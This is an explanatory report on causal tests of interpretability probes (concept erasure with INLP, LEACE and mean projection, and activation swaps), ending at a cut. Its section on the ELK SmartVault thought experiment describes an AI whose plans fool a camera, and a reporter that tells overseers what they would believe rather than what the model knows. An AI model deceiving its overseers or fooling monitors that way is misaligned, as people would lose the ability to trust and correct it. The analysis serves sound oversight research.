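# Causal tests of whether a probe's answers depend on the representations it reads

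## What a probe's answer can depend on

A probe is a small classifier that answers a question about an input from the numbers inside a neural network. Researchers train probes to find out what a network represents, such as the grammar of a sentence or whether a model with a hidden trigger is about to misbehave. When a probe answers correctly, the network may have already computed the answer, or it may only have kept enough of its input for the probe to work out the answer itself. Causal tests try to distinguish these explanations by changing something, usually the network's internal numbers or the task the probe has to learn, and recording what happens to the probe's answers.

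### Activations, layers and readers

A neural network processes an input in stages, called layers. Each layer takes in a list of numbers and produces another, and the numbers it computes for a given input are its activations. In a transformer, the design behind most current language models, text enters as tokens (words or pieces of words) and the network keeps one list of numbers, a vector, for each token. Layers add to this vector; they do not replace it. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the internal workings of networks, write the vectors after layer $\ell$, leaving out some rescaling steps, as

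$$h_\ell(x) = h_0(x) + \sum_{k=1}^{\ell} \left(\text{Attn}_k + \text{MLP}_k\right)$$

Here $h_0(x)$ is the encoding of the input $x$. The terms in the sum are the outputs of each layer's attention, which moves information between token positions, and its multilayer perceptron (MLP), which transforms the vector at each position. The encoding of the input therefore stays in the sum at every layer unless a later component writes a term that cancels it.

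A probe takes $h_\ell(x)$ and returns a prediction. The simplest kind, a linear probe, computes $\hat{y} = g(W h_\ell(x) + b)$, where training sets the weights $W$ and $b$ from labelled examples and $g$ turns the resulting scores into a prediction. A nonlinear probe adds one or more hidden layers, so it can compute more complex functions of $h_\ell(x)$. The network under study, the target network, does not change while the probe trains. It learned its own task earlier and now only supplies the vectors, so the probe's training does not take into account how the network uses them. Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, considers this separation a main limitation of the method.

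In this report, a reader is any device that answers questions from activations. Probes are one kind of reader. Another is the verbalizer, a language model that receives another model's activations and answers questions about them in words.

### The predictor and its reporter

A third kind of reader comes from a thought experiment in *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report from the Alignment Research Center (ARC). An AI system operates the many actuators of the SmartVault, a building that protects a diamond. The system's core is a predictor, a network that takes in camera footage and a proposed sequence of actions and predicts what the camera will show afterwards. The system carries out plans whose predicted footage looks good to people.

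But some plans make the footage look good by tampering with the camera. A thief could have the diamond while the screen still shows it on its pedestal. A predictor that forecasts the doctored footage accurately must represent the tampering somewhere in its activations. Christiano and colleagues therefore consider adding a second output, the reporter, which shares the predictor's internal computation and answers questions such as whether the diamond is still in the room. In the terms used above, the predictor is the target network and the reporter is a reader.

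People can give reliable training answers only for situations simple enough for them to understand. Two very different reporters would both answer correctly in those situations.

The direct translator reports what the predictor computed. If the predictor keeps a record of what is at each point in space, the direct translator finds the diamond's location and describes it in terms a person would use, such as "inside the SmartVault" or "inside a robber's pack". The human simulator takes only the original footage, the actions and the predicted footage from the predictor, and works out what a person who saw these would believe. In simple situations that person is right, so the two reporters give the same answers and have the same loss, the measure of error that training reduces. When a plan fools the camera, the direct translator reports the theft, but the human simulator reports that all is well.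 If the people who label the data make mistakes, training favours the human simulator because it copies them. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) uses the broader name "evaluation simulator" because whatever judges the answers need not be a person.

The human simulator also reads the predictor's activations, but it does not use the part that represents where the diamond really is.

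### Two questions about a correct answer

Asking whether a probe's success is "causal" can mean asking two different things. One is whether the network's behaviour depends on the information the probe decodes. The other is whether the probe's answer depends on the network's own conclusion or on traces of the input. The answers can differ, because the network could depend heavily on a conclusion that the probe never reads, or store a conclusion that the probe reads faithfully but no later layer uses. Discussions tend to merge the two questions. Barez and colleagues, for instance, put both under the heading "probe causality problem", along with the risk that a probe picks up some other feature that correlates with the property.

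Decoding a property from a model's representations does little to show that the model needed that property for its task. In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) trained sentence models to judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. For one set of models, they selected training sentences whose main verbs were all in the past tense, which made tense useless for the task. A probe could still recover tense from the models' sentence vectors. For the simplest model, which adds up word vectors, the probe scored 82.2%, compared with 82.4% when the same model was trained on an ordinary sample of the same size. Guessing would have scored 50%.

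The selection was imperfect because the automatic rule for labelling tense agreed with the standard labels only about 89% of the time. Much of the effect also came from the pretrained word vectors the models started with. In a separate comparison, replacing those vectors with random starting values cut the probe's score on tense from 83.7% to 60.1% for the same simple model. Even with these caveats, decoding information from a model does not show that the model uses it, because a probe can also find information that came with the word vectors and was never used. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) concludes that probing should only generate hypotheses, which researchers then need to confirm by other means, such as intervening on the activations.

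The second question is whether the reader returns a conclusion that the target network has computed, which is extraction, or computes the answer from information about the input that remains in the activations, which is reader-side inference. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, ask whether a successful probe shows that a representation encodes linguistic structure or whether the probe "has just learned the task". They point out that if a representation loses no information about the input, a sufficiently flexible probe could learn any task from it, given enough labelled examples.

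In principle, the activations of the usual kind of language model lose no information about the input. Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, proved that different prompts almost surely produce different activations at the last token. Activations vary so smoothly with the network's weights that, for any two prompts, the weight settings that give both the same activations are either all possible settings or a set of zero volume. Nikolaou and colleagues rule out the first case by showing how to construct a setting that gives the two prompts different activations. Random initial weights therefore fall outside the zero-volume set with probability one, and ordinary training does not move them into it. The team also compared about five billion pairs of prompts in existing models and found no pair with the same activations.

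They then recovered the text with an algorithm that works through a prompt one token at a time, running the network on candidate tokens until one reproduces the observed activations. On 100 prompts of 20 tokens each, the algorithm recovered every token from the activations of GPT-2 Small, an early OpenAI language model.

This result is strong evidence about what information is present, but weaker evidence about what a small probe can extract. The algorithm can run the target network as many times as needed and has the activations at every position, while a probe with a single weight matrix has no comparable resources. The representations of different prompts can also be very close together. In the first layer of Llama-3.1-8B, the closest pair in the sample was 0.001 apart. *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (2026) describes the problem as having a single correct answer that is difficult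 to compute efficiently. The theorem therefore implies that reader-side inference is never impossible for lack of information, but whether a particular probe does it is an empirical question.

*TabPFN Through The Looking Glass* (2026) examines a transformer that makes predictions from tables of data, using the task of predicting $z = a \cdot b + c$. At the position where the network produces its answer, a probe can recover the inputs very accurately from layer 5 onward, though accuracy drops at the last layer. The paper interprets this as a sign that the network copies its inputs forward. A probe for $z$ at that position could therefore use the inputs as well as anything the network had computed from them.

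Jin and Rinard (2023), in *Emergent Representations of Program Semantics in Language Models Trained on Programs*, faced the same difficulty with a language model that writes short programs for a robot on a grid. Their probes could tell from the model's activations which way the robot would be facing partway through a program. The model may keep track of the robot, but the direction also follows from the starting position and the turns so far, so a probe could learn to work it out if the activations contained a plain record of these. The worry is stronger for verbalizers, because they are themselves capable language models. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (2025) considers whether they implicitly reconstruct the input text and answer from that.

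A test has to establish which part of the activations the reader's answer depends on. Asking only whether the answer depends on the activations does not help, because a reader that receives nothing else depends on them trivially, whether it translates or simulates.

### An example with three bits

As an illustration, suppose a layer stores three bits: two inputs, $a$ and $b$, and their exclusive-or $z$, which is 1 when exactly one of $a$ and $b$ is 1. The rest of the network reads the stored $z$ and outputs it. Reader 1 returns the stored $z$. Reader 2 ignores $z$ and computes the exclusive-or from $a$ and $b$.

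Both readers are right on all four possible inputs. More data would not distinguish them, because the stored $z$ is consistent with the stored $a$ and $b$ on every input. The readers can disagree only on a state of the layer that no input produces, such as $a=1$, $b=0$, $z=0$. Creating that state requires editing the activations.

The table compares three edits. Erasing $z$ means setting it to 0 on every input. Swapping $z$ means replacing it with its value from a run on another input, chosen so that the two values are opposite. Swapping the whole layer means copying all three bits from that other run. For each edit, the table shows on how many of the four inputs each answer still equals the exclusive-or of the original inputs.

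| Edit to the layer | Network's output | Reader 1 (returns $z$) | Reader 2 (computes from $a$ and $b$) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Erase $z$ alone | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Swap $z$ alone | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| Swap the whole layer | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Suppose the input is $a=1$, $b=0$, so $z=1$, and the other run has $a=1$, $b=1$, so $z=0$. If we swap only $z$, the layer holds $a=1$, $b=0$, $z=0$. The network and Reader 1 then give 0, but Reader 2 still gives 1. If we swap the whole layer, it holds $a=1$, $b=1$, $z=0$, and all three give 0.

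The whole-layer swap looks impressive, since both readers switch to the answer for the other input, but it only confirms the trivial dependence. Of the three edits, only those to $z$ alone separate the readers. Even these do so only if the experimenter records what the reader answers. The column for the network's output would be the same with Reader 1 attached, with Reader 2 attached, or with no reader at all. An experimenter who erases $z$ and watches only the output learns that the network depends on $z$, which settles the first question and leaves the second where it was. (An edit to $a$ alone would also separate the readers, from the other side: Reader 2 would change its answer, while Reader 1 and the network would not.)

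Restricting the reader to a linear probe would settle this case. No weighted sum of $a$ and $b$ with a cutoff reproduces the exclusive-or, so a linear probe that is right on all four inputs must be using $z$. But this depends on the question being an exclusive-or. If the question were whether $a$ and $b$ are both 1, a linear probe could check whether their sum exceeds 1.5, and it would score 100% even if the network had never computed the answer.

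The example is also simplified in that each bit has its own place. In a real network, the experimenter has to find $z$ first. If the edit to $z$ also damages $a$ and $b$, Reader 2 will fail and look like Reader 1. If the network keeps a second copy of $z$ elsewhere in the layer, a reader that returns that copy will be unaffected by the edit and look like Reader 2.

Researchers have taken four positions on causal tests. The first is to use amnesic probing, which removes a property from the activations and measures how the network's behaviour changes. The second is to use interchange interventions, which put part of the activations from one run into another and let the network finish. Jin and Rinard take a third position, leaving the activations as they are and testing the probe by changing the rules it has to learn. The fourth is to trust no such test in the worst case. Christiano and colleagues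 want a training method that works however the predictor reasons, and by that standard one plausible human simulator that passes a test is enough to reject the test.

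## Removal tests: erasing information and watching the network's behaviour

Amnesic probing assumes that if a network uses a property for a task, removing that property from its activations should make the network worse at the task. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) proposed the method in *Amnesic Probing* because a probe's accuracy is no evidence for or against the network's use of a property. They also argue that if removal makes little or no difference, the property contributes little to how the network solves the task. The method still starts with a probe, because if no probe can predict the property, there is nothing to remove.

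Researchers still apply removal tests to language models. *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking* (2026), for example, uses erasure to test whether a model's reports about itself and its behaviour have separate causes inside the model.

### Iterative nullspace projection

To remove a property, Elazar and colleagues used iterative nullspace projection (INLP), an algorithm from Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020), in *Null It Out*. It needs a set of activation vectors $x$, each with a label for the property, such as a word's part of speech. A linear classifier with weight matrix $W$ bases its prediction on $Wx$, so it is blind to any part of $x$ that lies in the null space of $W$, the set of vectors for which $Wx = 0$. The algorithm exploits this blindness:

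1. Train a linear classifier $W_0$ to predict the property.
2. Project every vector onto the null space of $W_0$. This deletes the components that the classifier relied on and keeps the rest.
3. Train a new classifier $W_1$ on the projected vectors, project again, and continue until no new linear classifier does better than always guessing the most common label.

The product of these projections is a single matrix,

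$$P = P_{N(W_m)} \cdots P_{N(W_1)} P_{N(W_0)}$$

and the edited activation is $Px$. If the property has two values, each classifier is a single vector $w$, its projection is $I - ww^\top / \lVert w \rVert^2$, and each round removes one direction. A property with 41 values can cost 41 directions a round.

One round of INLP is rarely enough, because many directions can each predict a property to some degree. Ravfogel and colleagues tested this on word vectors, using classifiers that tell male-associated from female-associated words. After they deleted ten hand-picked directions, such as the difference between the vectors for "he" and "she", a linear classifier still had 80.7% accuracy. Ten rounds of INLP reduced its accuracy to 54.4%, and 35 rounds to 49.3%. But a small network with one hidden layer still had 85.0% accuracy after all 35 rounds. Ravfogel and colleagues designed INLP only to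 defeat linear classifiers, and they say it offers no protection against nonlinear ones.

### Two controls

Deleting a large part of a vector is likely to harm the network's performance somewhat, whatever that part represents. Elazar and colleagues therefore repeat each experiment, removing the same number of randomly chosen directions instead. They count a drop in performance as evidence of use only if it is larger than the drop from random removal.

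The classifiers may also have relied on something that merely correlates with the property. For instance, a word's position in the sentence is related to its grammatical role. To check for this, Elazar and colleagues attach a short code for the property's correct value to each edited vector and retrain only the final word-prediction step. If performance recovers, the loss of the property is enough to explain the drop.

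This second control is more lenient than it looks, because the labels and the extra training raise accuracy even when no information has been removed. When Elazar and colleagues attached the labels to unedited vectors and retrained, accuracy rose three to four points above the original network's. An edited network that only returns to its original accuracy has therefore not recovered everything.

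### The BERT experiments

Elazar and colleagues tested BERT, a language model trained to predict hidden words. They erased six properties, one at a time, from the activations of its last layer and recorded how often it still predicted the right word. Before any erasure, BERT is right about 94% of the time when the whole sentence is visible, which makes the task close to copying.

Removing dependency labels, which give a word's grammatical relation to another word (such as subject or object), cut the network's accuracy from 94.1% to 7.1%, while removing the same number of random directions cut it to 12.3%. The gap was much wider for coarse part of speech (such as noun or verb), where accuracy was 61.9% after removing that information and 89.7% after removing random directions. The corresponding figures were 12.3% and 56.5% for a finer set of part-of-speech labels, and 83.1% and 92.6% for named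 entities, such as people and places. Linear probes could find where phrases start and end with 85.1% and 83.1% accuracy, compared with about 59% for guessing, but removing this information slightly raised the network's accuracy, from 94.0% to 94.2% and 94.3% respectively.

Elazar and colleagues concluded that dependency labels, part of speech and named entities matter for word prediction, and that BERT does not use phrase boundaries at this point in the network. Across the six properties, probe accuracy had almost no correlation with importance, measured as the drop in word-prediction accuracy after removal (rank correlation of about 0.09 in absolute value, p = 0.87).

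The errors an edit causes are the best evidence that it hit its target. In a harder version of the task, with the word itself hidden, removing coarse part of speech cut accuracy from 57.0% to 33.3%, while random removal left it at 54.6%. Accuracy fell most for particles, such as "to", from 96.4% to 18.7%. It fell almost as far for conjunctions, from 78.0% to 4.3%, but only about nine points for nouns. Where the model had predicted "and", "of" and "a", it now predicted "rotate", "say" and "final", as we would expect if it could no longer tell which kind of word belonged in the gap.

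The result for dependency labels is much weaker. INLP identified 738 directions to remove, and a BERT vector has only 768 dimensions, so little of the vector can have survived. Removing random directions did almost as much damage, and with the word hidden, accuracy was 4.7% after either the targeted or the random removal. Adding the labels back raised accuracy with the word visible to only 73.8%.

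The number of directions removed also complicates the comparison with probe accuracy. INLP removed 738 directions for dependency labels, 585 for fine part of speech, 264 for coarse part of speech, 133 for named entities, 36 for phrase starts and 22 for phrase ends. The more directions it removed, the more performance dropped. A property's measured "importance" may therefore partly reflect how much of the vector INLP deleted, and Elazar and colleagues decline to rank the properties for this reason. With only six properties, a correlation test would also miss all but a very strong relationship between probe accuracy and the drop in performance. Still, the phrase-boundary result alone shows that a property can be easy to decode from a layer even when the rest of the network doesn't need it there.

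### Collateral damage

INLP deletes whatever its classifiers use, so it is only as precise as they are. Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022), in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, proved that these classifiers can learn the wrong directions even in favourable conditions. They consider vectors in which some coordinates carry the property, and are enough to predict it perfectly, while others carry what the network needs for its task. A classifier trained to maximise the margin between the classes will still put weight on the task coordinates if they help to separate the examples nearest the boundary. Projecting out the resulting direction mixes the two sets of coordinates or deletes task information.

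A network's accuracy can therefore fall after INLP even if the network never used the property, and Kumar and colleagues name amnesic probing as a method that would lead researchers to misread such a fall. In their experiments, INLP removed more task information as the correlation between property and task grew, until the network performed at chance. The random control would not reveal this problem, since random directions have no particular connection to the task. Restoring the property labels might not reveal it either, because when property and task are strongly correlated, the labels also help with the task and can mask the loss.

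Two later methods remove far fewer directions. Mean projection, which Haghighatkhah, Fokkens and colleagues (2022), in *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush*, proposed, trains no classifier. For each value $i$ of the property, it takes the difference between the mean vector of the examples with that value and the mean vector of all the others,

$$w_i = u_i - u_r$$

and projects the data once so that nothing remains along these differences. On gender in word vectors, one such projection gave about the same protection against linear classifiers as 35 rounds of INLP and disturbed the similarities between other words less.

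### How LEACE works

The other method, least-squares concept erasure (LEACE), comes with a proof. Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023), in *LEACE*, call a property linearly guarded when no linear classifier can predict it with a lower loss than a constant guess, for any convex loss. (A loss is convex if the loss at an average of several predictions is never higher than the average of their losses. The usual training losses are.) They proved that this holds exactly when the vectors have the same mean for every value $i$ of the property $Z$:

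$$\mathbb{E}[X \mid Z = i] = \mathbb{E}[X] \quad \text{for every } i$$

One direction of the proof shows that if all the class means coincide, a linear classifier can do no better than a constant guess. The classifier's average output over a class is its output at the class mean. Because the loss is convex, replacing every example with its class mean therefore cannot raise the expected loss. When the means coincide, this replacement makes every example identical, so the classifier gives the same output for all of them.

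Erasing a property from the reach of linear classifiers thus comes down to making the class means equal. Many edits would do that, including the trivial one of setting every vector to zero. LEACE is the linear edit, up to a constant shift, that moves the vectors least on average (in squared distance):

$$r(x) = x - A^{+} Q A\,(x - \mu)$$

Here $\mu$ is the mean of all the vectors. The matrix $A$ rescales them so that they vary equally in every direction, and its pseudoinverse $A^{+}$ undoes the rescaling. $Q$ projects onto the directions that correlate with the property after the rescaling. Read from right to left, the LEACE formula centres and rescales the vector, picks out the part that correlates with the property, returns that part to the original scale and subtracts it from the original vector.

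For a property with $k$ values, LEACE removes at most $k-1$ directions. Belrose and colleagues compared it with INLP on BERT, using 18 part-of-speech tags. Twenty rounds of INLP reduced the rank of the activations (the number of independent directions in which they vary) by 360, and a linear classifier could still predict the tags better than always guessing the most common one. LEACE reduced the rank by 17. The methods also gave different results for where in the network part of speech matters most, with erasure having its largest effect at layer 6 under INLP and at layer 11 under LEACE. Belrose and colleagues give more weight to the LEACE result, since an edit that deletes hundreds of dimensions could do harm for many reasons.

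### The 2025 rerun

In *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025) repeated three of the six BERT experiments with all three methods and both controls. The table gives word-prediction accuracy in percent after each edit and, in brackets, the accuracy after removing the same number of random directions. Unedited BERT scores 94.1%.

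| Method | Dependency labels | Fine part of speech | Coarse part of speech |
|---|---|---|---|
| INLP, original experiment | 7.1 (12.3) | 12.3 (56.5) | 61.9 (89.7) |
| INLP, rerun | 8.7 (4.7) | 14.6 (4.9) | 73.0 (90.2) |
| Mean projection | 79.5 (94.0) | 65.4 (93.9) | 86.9 (94.1) |
| LEACE | 86.8 (93.7) | 71.0 (94.0) | 90.2 (94.0) |

In the rerun, INLP failed the random control in two of the three cases, because the random projections did more damage than the targeted ones. For fine part of speech, this reverses the original finding, which was not secure because it depended on the number of rounds. INLP starts from random weights, which affect how many rounds it needs. For this property, it removed 765 directions in the rerun, compared with 585 in the original experiment, and with that many directions removed, the random control fell from 56.5% to 4.9%.

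Mean projection and LEACE passed the random control every time. They removed 41, 45 and 12 directions for the three properties, and removing that many random directions barely affected BERT. When Dobrzeniecka and colleagues restored the labels, accuracy rose to between 96.6% and 96.8% with both methods on all three properties, while INLP reached 87.1% on dependency labels. The pattern also held when the word was hidden. Removing fine part of speech with LEACE left accuracy at 37.6%, compared with 56.6% for the random control.

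The estimated effects are much smaller than in the original experiment. Removing dependency labels with LEACE causes a loss of 7 points, compared with 87 with INLP, and removing coarse part of speech causes a loss of 4 points, compared with 32. The order of the properties also changes, with fine part of speech now causing the largest loss, at 23 points. The results still support the original conclusion that BERT uses these grammatical properties.

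Dobrzeniecka and colleagues report figures from a single run, though they say other runs gave similar results. They could not obtain the data for named entities and phrase boundaries, so the original study's best-known null result still depends on INLP.

Passing both controls does not isolate the property either, because LEACE removes every direction that correlates with the labels, including directions that carry something else. He, Li and colleagues (2026) proved in *Erasing the Wrong Thing* that when the erased property is statistically associated with the task, no edit can hide it from linear classifiers both in the data as a whole and within each task group while keeping a usable linear signal for the task. One of their cases is chest X-rays, where the presence of a chest tube is strongly associated with a collapsed lung. After LEACE had erased chest-tube status from the vectors, attackers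 could still detect it among patients with the same diagnosis, and linear classifiers had become worse at the diagnosis itself.

### Completeness and selectivity

Canby, Davies and colleagues (2024), in *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?*, put numbers on these two kinds of failure. Completeness measures how thoroughly an edit changes the target property, and selectivity measures how little it changes other properties. To estimate both, they train separate validation probes on other data and compare the probes' answers before and after the edit. For a removal, full completeness means that the validation probe assigns equal probability to every value of the property. Full selectivity means that the probes for other properties answer exactly as before. The harmonic mean of completeness $C$ and selectivity $S$ is the edit's reliability,

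$$R = \frac{2CS}{C+S}$$

which is low if either of them is low. An edit that does nothing is perfectly selective but has little completeness, so it cannot score well.

Canby and colleagues applied the measures to BERT on subject–verb agreement. In "the boy with the keys locks the door", the verb must agree with "boy", not the nearer noun "keys". The methods had to change the number of the subject, singular or plural, while leaving the number of the nearer noun alone. In the last layer, INLP scored 0.33 for completeness, 0.78 for selectivity and 0.46 for reliability. RLACE, another linear removal method, did slightly worse, with a reliability of 0.43. AlterRep uses the same classifiers as INLP but pushes each vector across their boundaries, turning a singular subject into a plural one. It scored 1.00 for completeness, 0.72 for selectivity and 0.83 for reliability.

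No method was reliable at every layer. Edits based on nonlinear probes did best in layers 1 to 9, and AlterRep did best in layers 10 to 12. The removal methods were the least reliable in nearly every layer. More reliable edits also tended to change BERT's verb choices more.

Since INLP and AlterRep share their classifiers, the gap between them must come from how they use the classifiers' directions. Canby and colleagues suggest that removal itself is the problem, because no English noun has a "nullified" number and a validation probe never encounters such a vector in training. This explanation also weakens the completeness score as a measure of leftover information. If a validation probe answered "singular" with full confidence to every edited vector, its answers would contain no information about the subject, yet the edit would score zero for completeness because the probe did not split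 its probability evenly. The comparison is therefore better as an argument for replacing a value than as an estimate of how much information INLP leaves behind. It also did not include mean projection or LEACE.

### From the network's behaviour to the reader's answer

If an erasure is clean, passes both controls and lowers the network's performance, this is evidence that the network uses the property or something closely tied to it. This result alone is not evidence about a probe, because the measurement does not involve one. The earlier three-bit example, with inputs $a$ and $b$ and their exclusive-or $z$, showed this.

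An experimenter could instead erase the property and record the probe's answers. This test is uninformative for a linear probe because the theorem behind LEACE guarantees the result. After the edit, no linear classifier can beat a constant guess, whether the probe previously returned a stored conclusion or worked out the answer from the inputs. He et al. make a similar point about checks on private data, noting that a linear probe must drop to chance on the data used to fit LEACE.

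Suppose the layer stores only two bits, $a$ and $b$, each equally likely to be 0 or 1, and does not store whether both are 1. A linear probe can work that out by checking whether $a + b$ exceeds 1.5, and the next layer of the network does the same. Both bits correlate with the answer, so LEACE deletes the direction of their sum. This sends the inputs $(0,0)$ and $(1,1)$ to the same point, $(\tfrac12, \tfrac12)$, so no later computation can tell them apart. The sum is now 1 on every input, and the probe and the network both always answer no. Their performance falls together, just as it would if the network had stored the conclusion and the probe had read it, so the test can't distinguish the two cases.

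Linear erasure behaves very differently with the exclusive-or. If all three bits are present, neither $a$ nor $b$ alone correlates with $z$, so LEACE sets $z$ to ½ and leaves $a$ and $b$ unchanged. This is equivalent to the earlier edit that erased only $z$, so it distinguishes a reader that returns $z$ from one that computes its answer from $a$ and $b$. The test works here because $z$ has its own linear direction and has no linear correlation with $a$ or $b$, neither of which holds in general.

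If the layer stores only $a$ and $b$ and the next layer computes the exclusive-or, LEACE does nothing. The mean of $(a, b)$ is $(\tfrac12, \tfrac12)$ whether the exclusive-or is 0 or 1, so the condition for linear guarding already holds. LEACE also does nothing if the network has computed the conclusion but stores it in a form that no linear classifier can read. Linear erasure cannot remove such a conclusion, so the network's behaviour will not change, however much it depends on the conclusion.

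The natural remedy is to erase the property from nonlinear readers as well, but this takes away the inputs. *Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure* (2025) gives an upper bound on what can survive. If an edited vector $X'$ contains no information whatever about the property $Z$, the information it retains about the original vector $X$ satisfies

$$I(X'; X) \le H(X \mid Z)$$

where $H(X \mid Z)$ is the uncertainty about $X$ that remains once $Z$ is known. For two fair bits and their exclusive-or, the original vector holds two bits of information. Once the exclusive-or is known, only one bit of uncertainty remains, so a full erasure can keep at most one of the two. It might keep $a$ and throw away $b$, for example.

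If a later layer computes the exclusive-or, the erasure leaves the network right only half the time. This happens even though the edited layer stored only $a$ and $b$, so an experimenter might wrongly conclude that it stored the exclusive-or itself. The edit also harms a network that never computes the exclusive-or. Suppose its task is to say whether $a$ and $b$ are both 1. After the erasure, its answers cannot depend on whether the two bits agree, so it must answer yes as often when they agree as when they differ. It can then get at most three of the four inputs right, which it could also do by always answering no.

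Full erasure may not be achievable in practice. Belrose and colleagues conjecture that it is computationally intractable to hide a property from every nonlinear classifier without destroying other information, unless one knows in detail how the data were generated. A network could in principle store a property in something like encrypted form.

Davies and Khakzar (2024) describe a more general problem in *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability*. If removing either of two properties changes behaviour in the same way, the test cannot show which of them the network was using. Removing a conclusion often has the same effect as removing the inputs that determine it.

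### When removal changes nothing

A null result is also ambiguous, because the network may use the property elsewhere. Elazar and colleagues raise this possibility for their null result on phrase boundaries at BERT's last layer, since BERT might need the boundaries only in earlier layers. They then erased properties from one layer at a time. With the word hidden, removing phrase starts did the most harm at layers 5 and 7, though the loss was small, and removing phrase ends did the most harm at layer 6. The null result at the last layer was therefore no reason to think that BERT never uses phrase boundaries.

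The network may also recover an erased property. Elazar and colleagues erased coarse part-of-speech information from one of the first seven layers and trained new probes on the layers after it. With all words visible, these probes came within 6 to 13 points of their usual accuracy. Davies and Khakzar interpret such recovery as a sign that the erasure was incomplete, and as evidence against the view that BERT stores these properties only in linear form.

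That second inference does not follow. In the three-bit example, $a$, $b$ and $z$ are all stored linearly, so after an edit to $z$ alone, the next layer could recompute $z$ from $a$ and $b$. BERT could similarly recompute a word's part of speech from the word itself and its neighbours. Copies of that information may also have remained in the vectors of BERT's special tokens, such as the one that marks the end of a sentence, because the experiment did not edit them. Later layers could use anything stored there.

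Belrose and colleagues tried to prevent this by erasing part of speech at every layer. They fitted LEACE to the first layer, passed the edited activations to the next, fitted it again there, and repeated this through the last layer. They argue that INLP could not be used this way because the accumulated damage would turn the model's output into gibberish. They applied the procedure to two families of language models, LLaMA and Pythia, and measured prediction error in bits per byte of text. For the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA, erasing part of speech raised the error from 0.69 to 1.73, while erasing random directions left it at 0.69. They take this as strong evidence that such models rely heavily on linearly encoded part-of-speech information.

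The Pythia results call for more caution. In the largest model, with 12 billion parameters, the error rose from 0.62 to 3.20. A predictor that ignores context and uses only token frequencies would have scored 2.66. Losing part-of-speech information should not make a model worse than that predictor, so at least some of the increase must have another cause. Erasing at every layer makes a null result more informative, but it also adds possible explanations for a drop in performance.

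## Swap tests: putting one run's activations into another

Removing information can show that a network needed it, but usually not what the network used it for. Geiger, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks*, give the example of a network that adds four numbers. One hidden unit adds the first two, another adds the last two, and the network outputs the total. On the input 3, 4, 5, 2, both units hold 7. They use the example to show a weakness of attribution methods, which score how much each unit contributes to the output and give these two units the same score. Removal also fails to distinguish the units, because zeroing either one cuts the output from 14 to 7.

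Suppose we instead replace a unit's value with the one it has on another input, say 1, 1, 4, 4. Replacing the first unit's value gives an output of 2 + 7 = 9, and replacing the second's gives 7 + 8 = 15. From a claim about what a unit holds, we can now predict a particular new output, whereas with erasure we can predict only that performance will drop. If the claim is wrong, the predicted output will usually be wrong too.

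### Base inputs, source inputs and a predicted output

A swap test compares the network with an algorithm simple enough for a person to follow, such as "add the first two numbers, then add the third". The experimenter chooses an alignment map, which says which part of the activations stands for which variable of the algorithm. The test then has three steps:

1. Run the network on one input, the source, and record the chosen part of its activations.
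2. Run the network on another input, the base, overwrite the same part with the recorded values, and let the network finish.
3. Make the same change in the algorithm, giving the variable its value from the source while everything else comes from the base, and compare the two outputs.

The first two steps are an interchange intervention, also known as activation patching. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks*, define interchange intervention accuracy as the share of pairs of inputs for which the outputs match:

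$$\text{IIA} = \frac{1}{|X|^2}\sum_{b,\,s \,\in\, X} \mathbb{1}\!\left[\,\mathcal{A}_{V \leftarrow V(s)}(b) = \mathcal{N}_{L \leftarrow L(s)}(b)\,\right]$$

Here $X$ is the set of inputs, $b$ is the base and $s$ is the source. $\mathcal{A}$ is the algorithm with variable $V$, and $\mathcal{N}$ is the network with the corresponding part $L$. If the accuracy is 100% over all pairs, the algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network, meaning that interventions on one correspond to interventions on the other. *Causal and Compositional Abstraction* (2026) distinguishes this from a stricter relation that covers arbitrary interventions, because a swap can only insert values that some input produces.

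In a second example from the 2021 paper, a network adds three numbers, $x$, $y$ and $z$. The hypothesis is that some location in the network stores the partial sum $x + y$. The base is (1, 2, 3), for which the network outputs 6, and the source is (4, 5, 6), for which it outputs 15. The output after the swap depends on what the location holds:

| What the location holds | Output after the swap |
|---|---|
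| The partial sum $x + y$ | 9 + 3 = 12 |
| Only $x$ | 4 + 2 + 3 = 9 |
| The total $x + y + z$ | 15 |
| Nothing that affects the output | 6 |
| $x$ and $y$ side by side, not yet added | 4 + 5 + 3 = 12 |

The swap rules out the three middle rows, but the first and last rows give the same output. A successful swap therefore shows that the output depends on the first two numbers through this location, but not that the network has already added them.

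A network can also be right on every input and still fail swaps. In an example from the 2022 paper, a network with two hidden units decides whether two bits are both 1. The first unit holds $0.45x_1 + 0.05x_2$ and the second holds $0.05x_1 + 0.5x_2$. The network answers yes if the two values add up to more than 1. The hypothesis is that each unit stands for one bit. With (0, 1) as the base and (1, 0) as the source, swapping in the source's value for the first unit should produce a yes, but the units add up to only 0.95. Across both units, 6 of the 32 possible swaps fail, so the accuracy is 81.25%.

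That figure is less impressive than it sounds, because the algorithm predicts no change of output for most of these pairs, and a swap that never had any effect would score 75%. Interchange intervention accuracy should be compared with a baseline like this one. Geiger and colleagues counted only swaps that should change the output when they calculated the success rates in their 2021 study.

### Information with no causal role

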